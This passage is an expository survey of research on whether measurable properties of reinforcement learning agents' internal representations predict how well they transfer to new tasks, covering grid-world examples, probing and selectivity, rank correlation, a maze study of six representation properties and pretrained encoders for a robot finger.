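# Does a reinforcement learning agent's internal representation predict how well it generalises?

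## Representations, new environments and how the two are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment such as a game, a maze or a simulated robot's surroundings. Most modern agents are neural networks that turn their input, often the pixels of a screen, into a list of internal numbers, called the representation, and use those numbers to choose actions. Many researchers expect the structure of the representation to determine how well an agent performs when its environment changes.

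Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, put an agent on a 3 by 3 grid where it can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for stepping from the middle column into the right one, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to move right from every cell, so a representation that only has to support that policy can drop the agent's position altogether and merge all nine cells into one. Lehnert and colleagues call this a reward-maximising representation. A reward-predictive representation has to do more. Write $s$ for the starting cell, $a_1,\dots,a_t$ for a sequence of moves, $R_1,\dots,R_t$ for the rewards that follow and $\phi(s)$ for the representation of the cell. Then for every start and every sequence of moves,

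$$E[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t]=E[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid \phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t].$$

On this grid, the column alone satisfies the condition, so the nine cells can be merged into three. For example, an agent that starts on the left and moves right, up and right receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 whatever row it started in. If all nine cells were merged into one, moving right would seem to produce a reward one time in three.

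Now move the reward to the middle column and leave everything else alone, as Hlynsson (2021), in *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning*, does in the plainest version of the example. An agent on the left must still go right, but an agent on the right must go left. If the representation keeps the three columns, the agent only has to learn a new move for one of them. If it has merged all nine cells, the agent cannot tell left from right and no single move suits both. (In the original version by Lehnert and colleagues a barrier moves as well, and the columns survive that too.)

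To test more than one hand-made example, Lehnert and colleagues tried all 21,147 possible groupings of nine cells. They scored each grouping on one task by the reward it allowed the agent to earn and by its error in predicting sequences of rewards. They then tested the top 5 per cent under each score on other tasks. The agent earned more with the groupings chosen for low prediction error than with those chosen for reward. This held for column worlds, for 100 random tasks with a shared hidden structure, and for grids with movable walls and goals, which cannot be compressed without some loss. On these grids, the advantage shrank when the groupings were limited to three groups.

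The result has two limits. A representation that keeps all nine cells separate is always reward-predictive and safe, but nothing the agent learns in one cell carries over to another. Grouping the cells by column would not help in a task laid out in rows, so a representation is well structured only for some family of tasks.

### The parts of an agent

At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps a state or observation to an action. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function estimates the return still to come, from a state alone or from a state and an action.

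Two algorithms, DQN and PPO, come up often. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, which learns a value for every action and takes the action with the highest value, apart from some random exploration. It trains on random samples of stored experience, moving each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than a learned value function had predicted. It also removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent, in one round of updates.

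The DQN network of 2013 takes four grey 84 by 84 frames as input. Two convolutional layers scan the frames for local patterns, and a layer of 256 units turns the result into 256 numbers. These numbers are the representation, and the layers that compute them are the encoder. A final layer turns the representation into a value for each available action. The design and settings were the same for every game, but each game needed its own training. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

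### What is new, and what the agent may still learn

Atari games differ from one another in nearly everything, so when an agent trained on one game fails on another, the failure is hard to interpret. In *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) catalogued 52 environments by what varies within them, using driving as one example.

| What is new | What changes formally | When driving | Environments, of 52 |
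|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or goal | The reward function | Another journey | 19 |
| Appearance | How states turn into observations | Other weather or light | 27 |
| Layout | The states the agent starts from and meets | Another location | 39 |
| Dynamics | What each action leads to | Another road surface | 19 |

Thirty-two of the 52 vary more than one of these. Only one varies the dynamics alone and none varies the reward alone, so a single score for "generalisation" usually mixes several kinds of generalisation, and an agent can be good at one and bad at another. In one of Hlynsson's experiments, an agent changes its view of a toy car until the picture matches a target view. When he blocked some of the viewpoints, his method, which plans a route through a learned representation, lost about 10 per cent of its performance. When he replaced the cars with toy soldiers and other figures, its success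 rate averaged 16.7 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent on a car it had trained on. These kinds of change can also overlap. A new obstacle, for example, changes both the layout and the dynamics, because it affects where a move leads.

New environments also differ in how far they are from the training ones. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range that the same generator produces. Training on more levels would narrow the difference between training and test. A robot trained in simulation and then used in a real room is out of distribution (OOD), because it meets differences that no amount of similar simulated data would cover. For both cases, Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the average return on the training environments minus the average return on the held-out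 ones, though this gap has its own measurement problems.

Tests also differ in how much the agent may learn in the new environment. In a zero-shot test it learns nothing further. In frozen transfer only the layers after the encoder train on the new task, while in fine-tuning the whole network does. On the 3 by 3 grid, the choice of test changes the result. Zero-shot, the three-column representation does no better than the merged one, because both agents have learned to go right and walk into the wall if they start in the right column. Frozen transfer separates them, because the new later layers can use the column information, which the merged representation lacks. Fine-tuning may hide the difference again, because the encoder can relearn the information it discarded, leaving only the time this takes to measure. Lehnert and colleagues call their transfer "zero-shot" because the representation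 needs no relearning, but their agent does work out a new policy, so it is a case of frozen transfer.

Hlynsson's test with blocked viewpoints shows the same thing with real networks. PPO's zero-shot performance fell by 50 per cent, far more than that of his own method, but quickly returned to the top level with further training. DQN did not recover in the training time he gave it. When the reward changes, an agent with no further training can hardly pursue the new goal unless its input indicates which goal applies.

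### Four families of measure

The obvious way to judge a representation is to train an agent on it and measure the return. This is slow, and results vary so much between runs that many runs are needed. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) list many alternatives, most of which fit into four families.

One family of measures uses probes, which are small models that researchers train to read a chosen fact, such as the agent's position, from a frozen representation. Training a probe requires the true answer for every example, which is available in a simulator but often not in the real world. A second family measures geometry and doesn't need these answers. These measures describe how a batch of representations is spread out, for instance how many directions it effectively fills (its effective rank) or how much its dimensions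 vary together. A third family examines which states are close together in the representation, and whether neighbouring states call for similar actions or have similar values.

The last family replaces reinforcement learning with a faster task that should need the same information. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on recorded play from nine Atari games, without rewards, and then froze them. On each encoder they trained one linear layer to predict whether a reward occurs in a given state, and another to predict what an expert would do there. These layers are also probes, but their performance matters only as a stand-in for the return. A probing run took ten minutes, while reinforcement learning on the same frozen encoder took eight to twelve hours.

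Such a substitute can fail when rewarded states look very different from the others. A linear layer can then tell them apart even with an untrained encoder, so every encoder scores about the same and the ranking is noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their comparison also uses only the games that the encoders were trained on, so it provides evidence about how useful a representation is for learning, but only indirect evidence about how well it works in new environments.

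### Rank correlation and the third factor

To find out whether a measure predicts performance, researchers usually rank a set of agents by the measure, rank them again by return and compare the two orders. Suppose five agents score as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Agent | Probe accuracy (rank) | Return on unseen levels (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% (1) | 3.1 (2) | 1 |
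| B | 68% (2) | 2.4 (1) | 1 |
| C | 74% (3) | 5.0 (3) | 0 |
| D | 80% (4) | 9.7 (5) | 1 |
| E | 91% (5) | 8.8 (4) | 1 |

With $n$ agents, no ties, and $d$ for each difference in rank, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24}=0.8.$$

Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give -1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter that D's return is nearly twice C's. Five agents are too few to make a figure of 0.8 strong evidence. Of the 120 possible orders of five ranks, 8 give 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a figure this high about 7 per cent of the time.

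Zhang and colleagues publish scores for nine training setups. In these scores, the reward probe has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the main summary of the Atari results, and the expert-action probe has a correlation of 0.53. Their own reported figure for the expert-action probe is 0.39, apparently calculated over seven setups.

Something other than the representation can produce even a high, reliable correlation between probe accuracy and return. Suppose agent A trained for one million steps, B for two million, and so on up to E. Longer training could raise both the probe's accuracy and the return, so the two would correlate even if the representation had nothing to do with the return. Encoder size could have a similar effect in the nine Atari setups, because the two with a larger encoder also have the highest reward-probe scores. The correlation is still 0.89 over the other seven, which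 is fairly good evidence that encoder size doesn't explain it. But the setups also differ in their training objectives, and seven points are too few for many such checks.

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) examines a measure used in supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples. The measure describes the geometry of the path a network takes through training. It had seemed to track generalisation, but at some batch sizes the learning rate accounted for much of the correlation. One statistical remedy, from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), is to compute how much information a measure gives about generalisation once the training settings are known. According to *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), if this calculation allows for only two settings at a time, the others can still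 produce the correlation, but if it allows for all of them at once, the result is zero even for a measure that does matter.

Deliberately changing the representation gives stronger evidence. A researcher can corrupt part of a trained agent's representation and see whether the return falls. Differences in training time cannot explain the result, because there is only one agent. A researcher can also train two copies of an agent that differ only in one auxiliary task, an extra prediction added to training to shape the representation. This second design is weaker because the auxiliary task may also make the agent learn faster, so the agent that does better in the new environment may simply be better in every environment.

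### When the probe does the work

High probe accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning and provide little evidence of how the encoder organised information. If a representation loses no information about the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can recover any fact the input contains.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem, called selectivity, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the vectors that ELMo, a language network, computes for the words of a sentence. The real task was to name each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.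 A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3 per cent, but it reached 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

The ranking of representations can also depend on whether they are compared by accuracy or selectivity. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). A version with an untrained network in place of ELMo's trained layers still reached 96.3% accuracy.

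The same test works on the grid if each of the nine cells is randomly given one of three labels. If the representation keeps all nine cells apart, a linear probe predicts both the column and the random labels perfectly, so its selectivity is zero. If the representation keeps only the columns, the probe still predicts the column perfectly, but the best it can do on the random labels is guess the most common one in each column, which is right 63 per cent of the time on average. Selectivity then averages 37 points, so the representation that discards the rows scores higher.

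Control tasks have been criticised as a way of judging probes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built on prompts scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that a representation may help a probe learn even random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, so a probe that has to work harder gets a worse score. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for judging a probe.

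A policy may ignore a fact that a probe can read from its representation, and neither score would detect this. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier probing work in reinforcement learning for never checking its scores against the return.

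## Six properties of representations in a maze

Researchers had been freezing encoders for some years before anyone tried to use the representation itself to predict how well it would transfer, and their results were hard to interpret. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used Amidar, a Pac-Man-style Atari game in which the player earns points by walking along every line of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They wrote their own version of the game so they could alter one detail at a time. A trained DQN agent coped badly with small changes. When they filled in a single line segment before play began, for example, the agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten.

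Witty and colleagues then compared agents that had trained for different lengths of time, with smaller networks, or with random actions at the start of every episode. Agents that had started with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the standard agent in the altered games. They also froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps against enemies that moved by a new rule. After this retraining, the agents with random starts had no consistent advantage. So an agent can perform well zero-shot without having an encoder that transfers well when frozen.

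Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, moved layers between three Atari games, Berzerk, Krull and River Raid, in 111 training runs. Their agent was Rainbow, a version of DQN with several later improvements, whose network has five layers. They copied the first two or four layers of a trained network into a new one, froze or fine-tuned them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The copied layers often helped on Krull, where two frozen layers from Berzerk improved results. Copied layers did not improve results on Berzerk, whether they came from Krull or even from Berzerk itself.

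The strangest result came from River Raid, where no new agent found a useful policy when four of its five layers were copied from a successful agent and frozen. The new agents only had to learn a linear output layer, and a good setting for that layer existed because the original agent had used it. Transfer can therefore fail because the later layers train badly, even when the representation contains the information required for a good policy. With only three runs per condition, Tyo and Lipton could not say much about why the results differed between games.

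### A maze with 173 goals

Wang, Miahi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in a much simpler environment for *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022; journal version in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Their agent moves one cell at a time through a maze on a 15 by 15 grid, which it sees as a colour image with one pixel per cell. Walls leave 173 cells open. The agent starts in a random cell and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. The image shows the agent's position but not the goal's, which rules out a zero-shot test.

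Wang and colleagues first trained a DQN agent to reach one goal. Once it had completed 100 episodes in a row within the 100-step limit, they saved its encoder and froze it. They then attached a new value network with random weights and trained only that network, for 100,000 steps, to reach another goal. They repeated this with every open cell as the goal.

To obtain encoders that differed from one another, they trained them with nine auxiliary-task settings.

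| Setting | What the network learns to predict, besides action values |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing more |
| Input reconstruction | The image it has just received |
| Next state | The next representation, given the action |
| Successor features | The discounted sum of future representations |
| Reward | The next reward |
| Position | The agent's coordinates |
| One virtual goal | Action values for a goal at the centre |
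| Five virtual goals | Action values for goals at the centre and the four corners |
| Temporal contrast (ATC) | Which representation belongs to the state three steps later, from randomly shifted images |

They also varied the activation, the function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The alternative was the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which Pan, Banman and White (2019) introduced in *Fuzzy Tiling Activations*. FTA divides a range of numbers into bins and gives each bin its own output. In the maze experiments it usually had 20 bins covering the range from -2 to 2. An input of 0.55 falls in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, which outputs 1. The two neighbouring bins output 0.85 and 0.95, so that gradients can still flow, and the other 17 output zero. Pan and colleagues wanted sparse representations, in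 which most outputs are zero, to reduce interference. When few units are active in a state, an update for that state changes fewer of the weights that other states depend on.

The small ReLU network had 32 features. FTA turned the same 32 numbers into 640 features, so Wang and colleagues added a large ReLU network that also had 640. Nine settings on each of the three networks made 27 combinations, and three more bin widths for FTA without an auxiliary task brought the total to 30. Five runs of each combination produced 150 frozen representations. Testing each representation on 173 goals gave 25,950 representation-goal pairs.

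Three baselines show whether the learned encoder contributed anything. The scratch agent starts with random weights and trains its whole network on the new goal. The random agent keeps an untrained encoder frozen, and the input agent has no encoder and feeds the image straight into the value network. Transfer counts as successful only if an agent with the learned encoder outperforms the scratch agent. Every 10,000 steps, Wang and colleagues recorded the average return over the last 100 episodes. They added up the ten records, so the best possible score is about 10. The score depends heavily on how fast an agent learns. Echchahed and Castro call this sample efficiency, which they define as needing fewer samples to reach the same performance.

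Some new goals lie next to the training goal and others lie across the maze. Straight-line distance would be a poor guide to how much a task has changed, since a wall can separate two adjacent cells. Wang and colleagues instead solved the maze exactly for every goal and compared the routes. For a goal $g$, the successor representation counts how often the best policy visits each cell $s'$ when it starts from $s$, with later visits counting for less:

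$$\psi_g(s,s')=E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(S_t=s')\;\Big|\;S_0=s\Big].$$

The similarity of two goals $g$ and $h$ is the sum of $\psi_g(s,s')\,\psi_h(s,s')$ over all pairs of cells. It is large when the best routes to $g$ and $h$ pass through the same cells, and it mostly falls as the goals get farther apart.

### The six formulas

Wang and colleagues measured each representation on $N=1000$ transitions that an agent collected by moving at random. Here $\phi_i$ is the representation of state $s_i$, and $V_i$ is the highest action value that the trained network assigns to that state. For two states, $d^v_{ij}=|V_i-V_j|$ is the difference in value and $d^s_{ij}=\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert$ is the distance between representations.

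Complexity reduction asks how much work the encoder leaves for the value network. If two states have close representations but very different values, the value network has to compute a steep function, which should be harder to learn. The average steepness is

$$L_{\text{rep}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d^v_{ij}}{d^s_{ij}},\qquad \text{complexity reduction}=1-\frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\max}},$$

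where $L_{\max}$ is the largest $L_{\text{rep}}$ of any representation in the experiment.

Dynamics awareness compares the distance from each state to its successor $s_i'$ with the distance to a randomly chosen state $s_{r(i)}$:

$$\text{dynamics awareness}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert\phi_i-\phi_{r(i)}\rVert-\sum_i\lVert\phi_i-\phi_i'\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert\phi_i-\phi_{r(i)}\rVert}.$$

If successive states are on average half as far apart as random ones, it equals 0.5.

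Diversity is high when the encoder keeps states apart even though they have similar values. Merging such states may do no harm on the training goal but, as on the 3 by 3 grid, leave the agent unable to tell them apart when the goal moves. The formula scales both distances by their maximum:

$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\min\left(\frac{d^v_{ij}/\max d^v}{d^s_{ij}/\max d^s+0.01},\,1\right).$$

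Orthogonality is one minus the average absolute cosine between the representations of two states, so it equals 1 when all of them are at right angles:

$$\text{orthogonality}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|\langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle|}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert\,\lVert\phi_j\rVert}.$$

Sparsity is the share of features that are zero, averaged over states. With $d$ features,

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{1}{dN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbf 1(\phi_{i,k}=0).$$

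A feature that responds to a few states and a dead feature, which never responds, both raise this number, but only the first is useful.

Non-interference concerns learning rather than a fixed set of vectors. DQN trains towards a target computed from an older copy of the network, which it replaces every 64 updates. Let $e_{t,i}(\theta)$ be the squared gap between that target and the value that weights $\theta$ assign to transition $i$. The interference of one round of updates is the average change in this error,

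$$U_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[e_{t,i}(\theta_{t+1})-e_{t,i}(\theta_t)\big],\qquad \text{non-interference}=1-\frac{I}{I_{\max}},$$

where $I$ is the average of the worst tenth of the $U_t$ and $I_{\max}$ is the highest $I$ of any representation.

An invented example with three states shows how the formulas behave. Their representations are $A=(3,0)$, $B=(0,4)$ and $C=(3,4)$, and their values are 0, 1 and 1.

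| Pair | Distance | Cosine | Difference in value | Steepness | Term in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| A, C | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 (capped) |
| B, C | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average steepness is 0.15. If $L_{\max}$ is 0.5, complexity reduction is $1-0.15/0.5=0.70$. Orthogonality is $1-(0+0.6+0.8)/3=0.53$. Diversity counts each pair twice, and the three pairings of a state with itself add nothing, so it is $1-2(0.99+1+0)/9=0.56$.

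If the agent had trained on another goal, for which C is worth 0.4 instead of 1, and had ended up with the same three vectors, diversity would drop to 0.45 and complexity reduction to 0.67, while orthogonality would stay at 0.53. With the original goal, doubling every feature halves the steepness and raises complexity reduction from 0.70 to 0.85, although the representation contains no new information and the next layer could undo the change by halving its weights.

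### What transferred

ReLU representations often transferred very well to goals similar to the training goal, and better than FTA representations. On less similar goals, many ReLU representations scored well below their scratch baseline, and some did nearly as badly as the raw image input. Almost all FTA representations beat their scratch baseline, and their scores hardly declined as the goals became less similar. The large ReLU network followed the same pattern as the small one, so the number of features does not explain FTA's advantage.

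*Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Miahi, 2022), a thesis from the same project, gives average scores. The last two columns are multiples of the scratch score in the same row. The auxiliary task is the best one for each activation (five virtual goals for ReLU and successor features for FTA).

| Value network | Activation | Scratch score | Frozen, no auxiliary task | Frozen, best auxiliary task |
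|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | ReLU | 7.63 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Two hidden layers | FTA | 8.49 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Linear | ReLU | 8.29 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Linear | FTA | 5.92 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

The product is about 9.6 for the best ReLU setting and about 9.3 for the best FTA setting. FTA was the safer choice across auxiliary tasks, but ReLU could match it when the auxiliary task used a set of practice goals spread over the maze, which is close to training on the test tasks.

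Wang and colleagues report that nothing transferred when the value function was linear. Miahi's figures show one apparent exception, FTA with successor features, which scored 1.19 times its from-scratch baseline. However, that baseline, a linear FTA agent, was weak, and the score of about 7.0 is still below the 8.3 that a linear ReLU agent reached from scratch. The linear probes of the previous section may therefore mislead, because a frozen representation can support fast learning through a small non-linear network and still appear useless with a linear one.

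No auxiliary task was best overall. Predicting successor features was among the best choices for FTA but among the worst for small ReLU networks. Miahi found that only temporal contrast and five virtual goals gave small ReLU networks good results on both near and distant goals. When he removed the random image shifts from temporal contrast, most of its benefit disappeared, and the shifts alone worked about as well as the full method. Comparing only the complete auxiliary tasks would not have shown that the shifts produced most of this benefit.

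Wang and colleagues then plotted each property against average transfer score. For ReLU, representations with low complexity reduction or low diversity clearly did worse. Sparsity showed no clear relation to the score. Non-interference was high for almost every representation, so it could not separate good from bad. Miahi suspects this is because the maze has so few states, and the agent stores so much experience, that the network can memorise them all. For both activations, the best representations tended to sit away from the extremes, with high complexity reduction for their type, fairly high dynamics awareness, and medium orthogonality and sparsity.

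### How much of the pattern is the activation?

The lowest FTA values for complexity reduction and diversity are above the highest ReLU values. In Miahi's plots, the average steepness ranges from 0.07 to 5.06 for small ReLU networks, from 0.04 to 3.71 for large ones, and from nearly 0 to 0.03 for FTA. If all the representations were ranked together, complexity reduction would mostly reflect which activation the network used.

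That matters because FTA does more than make values easier to compute. It also changes how the value network learns, because that network receives 640 mostly inactive inputs, and the FTA agent learned faster even from scratch (8.49 against 7.63). The activation is a third factor of the kind described in the previous section, since it can raise the property and the score in separate ways. Scale may add to this, because complexity reduction depends on the magnitude of the features, which differs between the two activations.

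Among ReLU representations, the better ones had higher complexity reduction, but the best three FTA representations had some of the lowest values of complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity in their group. Miahi interprets this as a single curve that rises to a peak at a steepness of about 0.03, then falls because an encoder that makes the old task too easy has overfitted to it. This may be right, but the peak lies just where the ReLU networks stop and the FTA networks begin, so these data cannot distinguish one curve from two separate relations. Testing this would require ReLU encoders with a steepness below 0.03, or FTA encoders well above it.

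The finding that the best representations avoid the extremes is weaker than it sounds. If a property had nothing to do with transfer, there would still be an 87 per cent chance that none of the top three of the 45 small ReLU representations had the highest or lowest value. The middle range is also loosely defined. Wang and colleagues describe the best representations as having medium orthogonality, while Miahi, who worked on the same experiments, calls it low. The 25,950 pairs make the average scores precise, but each property has only 150 values, from 30 ways of training an encoder.

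Two of the six properties, complexity reduction and diversity, have a correlation of 0.90 across the representations, so they can hardly count as separate findings. Both use the value function of the training task. This is legitimate for prediction, because a researcher has that function before any transfer test begins, but it means the measures describe how the representation fits the old goal. As the three-state example showed, the same vectors would receive different scores after training on another goal. The old values may be a fair substitute for the new ones when the new goal is nearby, but there is less reason to expect this for a goal across the maze, which is where ReLU representations failed. Orthogonality, sparsity and dynamics awareness avoid this problem because they never use the values, but they also showed less of a pattern.

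Beyond measuring correlations, Miahi trained encoders to have the properties. One auxiliary loss rewarded both dynamics awareness and orthogonality. It improved transfer for all three kinds of network compared with no auxiliary task. Small ReLU networks transferred about as well as with temporal contrast, but large ReLU networks still did no better than training from scratch. The other loss rewarded complexity reduction and orthogonality. It drove complexity reduction to its maximum in every network, but only small ReLU networks transferred better. FTA networks transferred worse, and large ReLU networks did worse than an untrained encoder.

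This result shows that complexity reduction can be perfect while transfer collapses. Miahi attributes the collapse to changes in the other properties. The loss sharply reduced dynamics awareness and, in large ReLU networks, pushed orthogonality and sparsity close to 1. But Miahi proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each loss changed several properties at once. Another auxiliary task in the thesis, based on the Laplacian (a description of which states lie within easy reach of each other), raised dynamics awareness but produced the worst ReLU representations. This time Miahi attributes the failure to a fall in diversity and complexity reduction. With five usable properties and no fixed weights for combining them, at least one will usually fit the outcome. A stricter test would fix a formula using some of the encoders and then predict the scores of the rest.

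### Atari game modes and later work

Wang and colleagues used three Atari games, Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, to test whether the findings hold outside the maze. The original cartridges let players choose between modes. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, some modes add trucks and faster or heavier traffic. The researchers trained Rainbow on the default mode for 200 million frames, froze its convolutional layers and trained the remaining layers on other modes for 10 million frames. Agents with the frozen encoder generally did better than agents trained from scratch, while a frozen random encoder mostly prevented the agent from learning at all. This was a success for transfer, since Tyo and Lipton had seen frozen layers fail even within a single game.

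Training had also changed the properties. Average steepness fell sharply in all three games.

| Game | Steepness, random encoder | Steepness, trained encoder | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6.034 | 0.229 | 26 |
| Space Invaders | 6.908 | 0.228 | 30 |
| Freeway | 4.178 | 0.029 | 144 |

Orthogonality and sparsity also rose. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the properties matter beyond the maze, but the comparison cannot establish a correlation between any property and transfer. For each game, it includes only one training method and one untrained encoder. With two data points, any property that differs between them has a rank correlation of 1 or -1 with the return. Training changes almost everything about a network, so many properties that have no bearing on transfer would also correlate perfectly with the return. The comparison lacks a range of trained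 encoders for the same game that differ in how well they transfer.

Dynamics awareness rose with training in Freeway and fell in the other two games, yet the encoder transferred in all three, so high dynamics awareness is not necessary for transfer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this property may suit mazes, where the walls don't move, better than games in which the player destroys most of what is on the screen.

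*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) covers a wider range of encoders than the Atari test. It scores 14 frozen vision encoders without training a policy and compares the scores with success rates over 21 tasks. The correlation is strong when the policy learns from few demonstrations but falls to 0.24 with the largest number, probably because a policy with more data can make up for a weak representation. The maze results may also apply only when training is limited. Wang and colleagues allowed only 100,000 steps on a frozen encoder, and they note that different properties might matter if the encoder could keep learning.

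No one seems to have repeated all six measurements on a new collection of agents. Recent work has mostly studied single parts of the project or used other measures. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses effective rank and the share of dormant units to compare an agent that learns a representation with one that has no encoder. It therefore has the same two-point problem as the Atari test. It also treats inactive units as damage, whereas the sparsity formula gives a representation a better score for having them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) proposes a simpler alternative to FTA that makes both the representation and the gradients sparse.

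Orthogonality has had the most direct test. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains an encoder to predict its own future representations, for agents that must handle new rewards zero-shot. It varies the weight of a penalty that keeps the representations from pointing in similar directions. Without the penalty, the representations grow more alike during training. A weight of 0.01 gave significantly higher returns than no penalty, though over four runs, and a weight of 1 worked best. This is consistent with the maze results, where ReLU representations with orthogonality near zero transferred badly.

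## Predicting a robot's robustness from its image encoder

Robots often have to do the same task when the colours, lighting or objects look different from those in training, whereas in the maze the goal moved and the picture stayed the same. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, examined whether measurements on an image encoder can predict how well a robot copes with such changes. They trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies, then tested the policies zero-shot in environments that differed increasingly from the training environment.

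The robot is a single finger with three joints, working in a bowl-shaped stage with a cube inside. The finger has to reach the cube in one task and push it to a target position in the other. A frozen encoder turns each camera image into ten numbers. The policy, a network with two hidden layers, receives these numbers, the finger's joint angles and velocities, and, for pushing, the target position. It therefore relies on the encoder mainly for the cube's position.

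All 240 encoders are variational autoencoders (VAEs). An autoencoder consists of two networks: the encoder compresses an image $x$ into a few numbers $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. The variational kind encodes each image as a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ instead of a single point, and its training maximises

$$E_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

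The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises distributions that differ from a fixed normal distribution $p(z)$, which limits how much the encoder can store. When $\beta$ is 1, the expression is the ELBO, a lower bound on the log probability the model gives the image. A larger $\beta$ increases compression and tends to give each number a separate meaning.

Träuble and colleagues trained 120 encoders, using ten random seeds for each combination of three values of $\beta$, the penalty introduced at once or gradually, and images with or without noise. They trained another 120 with the same settings and a form of weak supervision that encourages the separation of meanings. For reaching, they trained 20 policies on each encoder, and for pushing, 10 policies on each of 96 encoders. They then repeated the policy training with an extra penalty on the weights of the policy's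 first layer.

This design avoids one problem of the maze study, where the activation function changed both the representation and how the value network learned from it. Here, every encoder passes ten numbers to the same kind of policy network, trained in the same way. If policies that use one encoder consistently do better than policies that use another, the representation must be responsible, though perhaps through a property nobody measured.

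### From new colours to a real robot

Träuble and colleagues trained the encoders on simulated images of cubes in eight colours, but trained the policies with only four of those colours. This let them separate changes that were new only to the policy from changes that were also new to the encoder.

| Setting | What the robot sees | New to the policy? | New to the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cubes in the four training colours | No | No |
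| OOD1 | Cubes in colours held back from the policy | Yes | No |
| OOD2-sim | Cubes in colours outside the original eight | Yes | Yes |
| New shape | A sphere instead of a cube | Yes | Yes |
| OOD2-real | Images from the real robot | Yes | Yes |

The policies were more robust than the results for the Atari agents in the previous section might suggest. The encoders had trained only on the cube, but when a sphere in a training colour replaced it, every reaching policy still came within 5 cm of the sphere on average. Almost 70 per cent of the policies did so when the sphere's colour was also new to the encoder.

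### Testing a probe under the same shift

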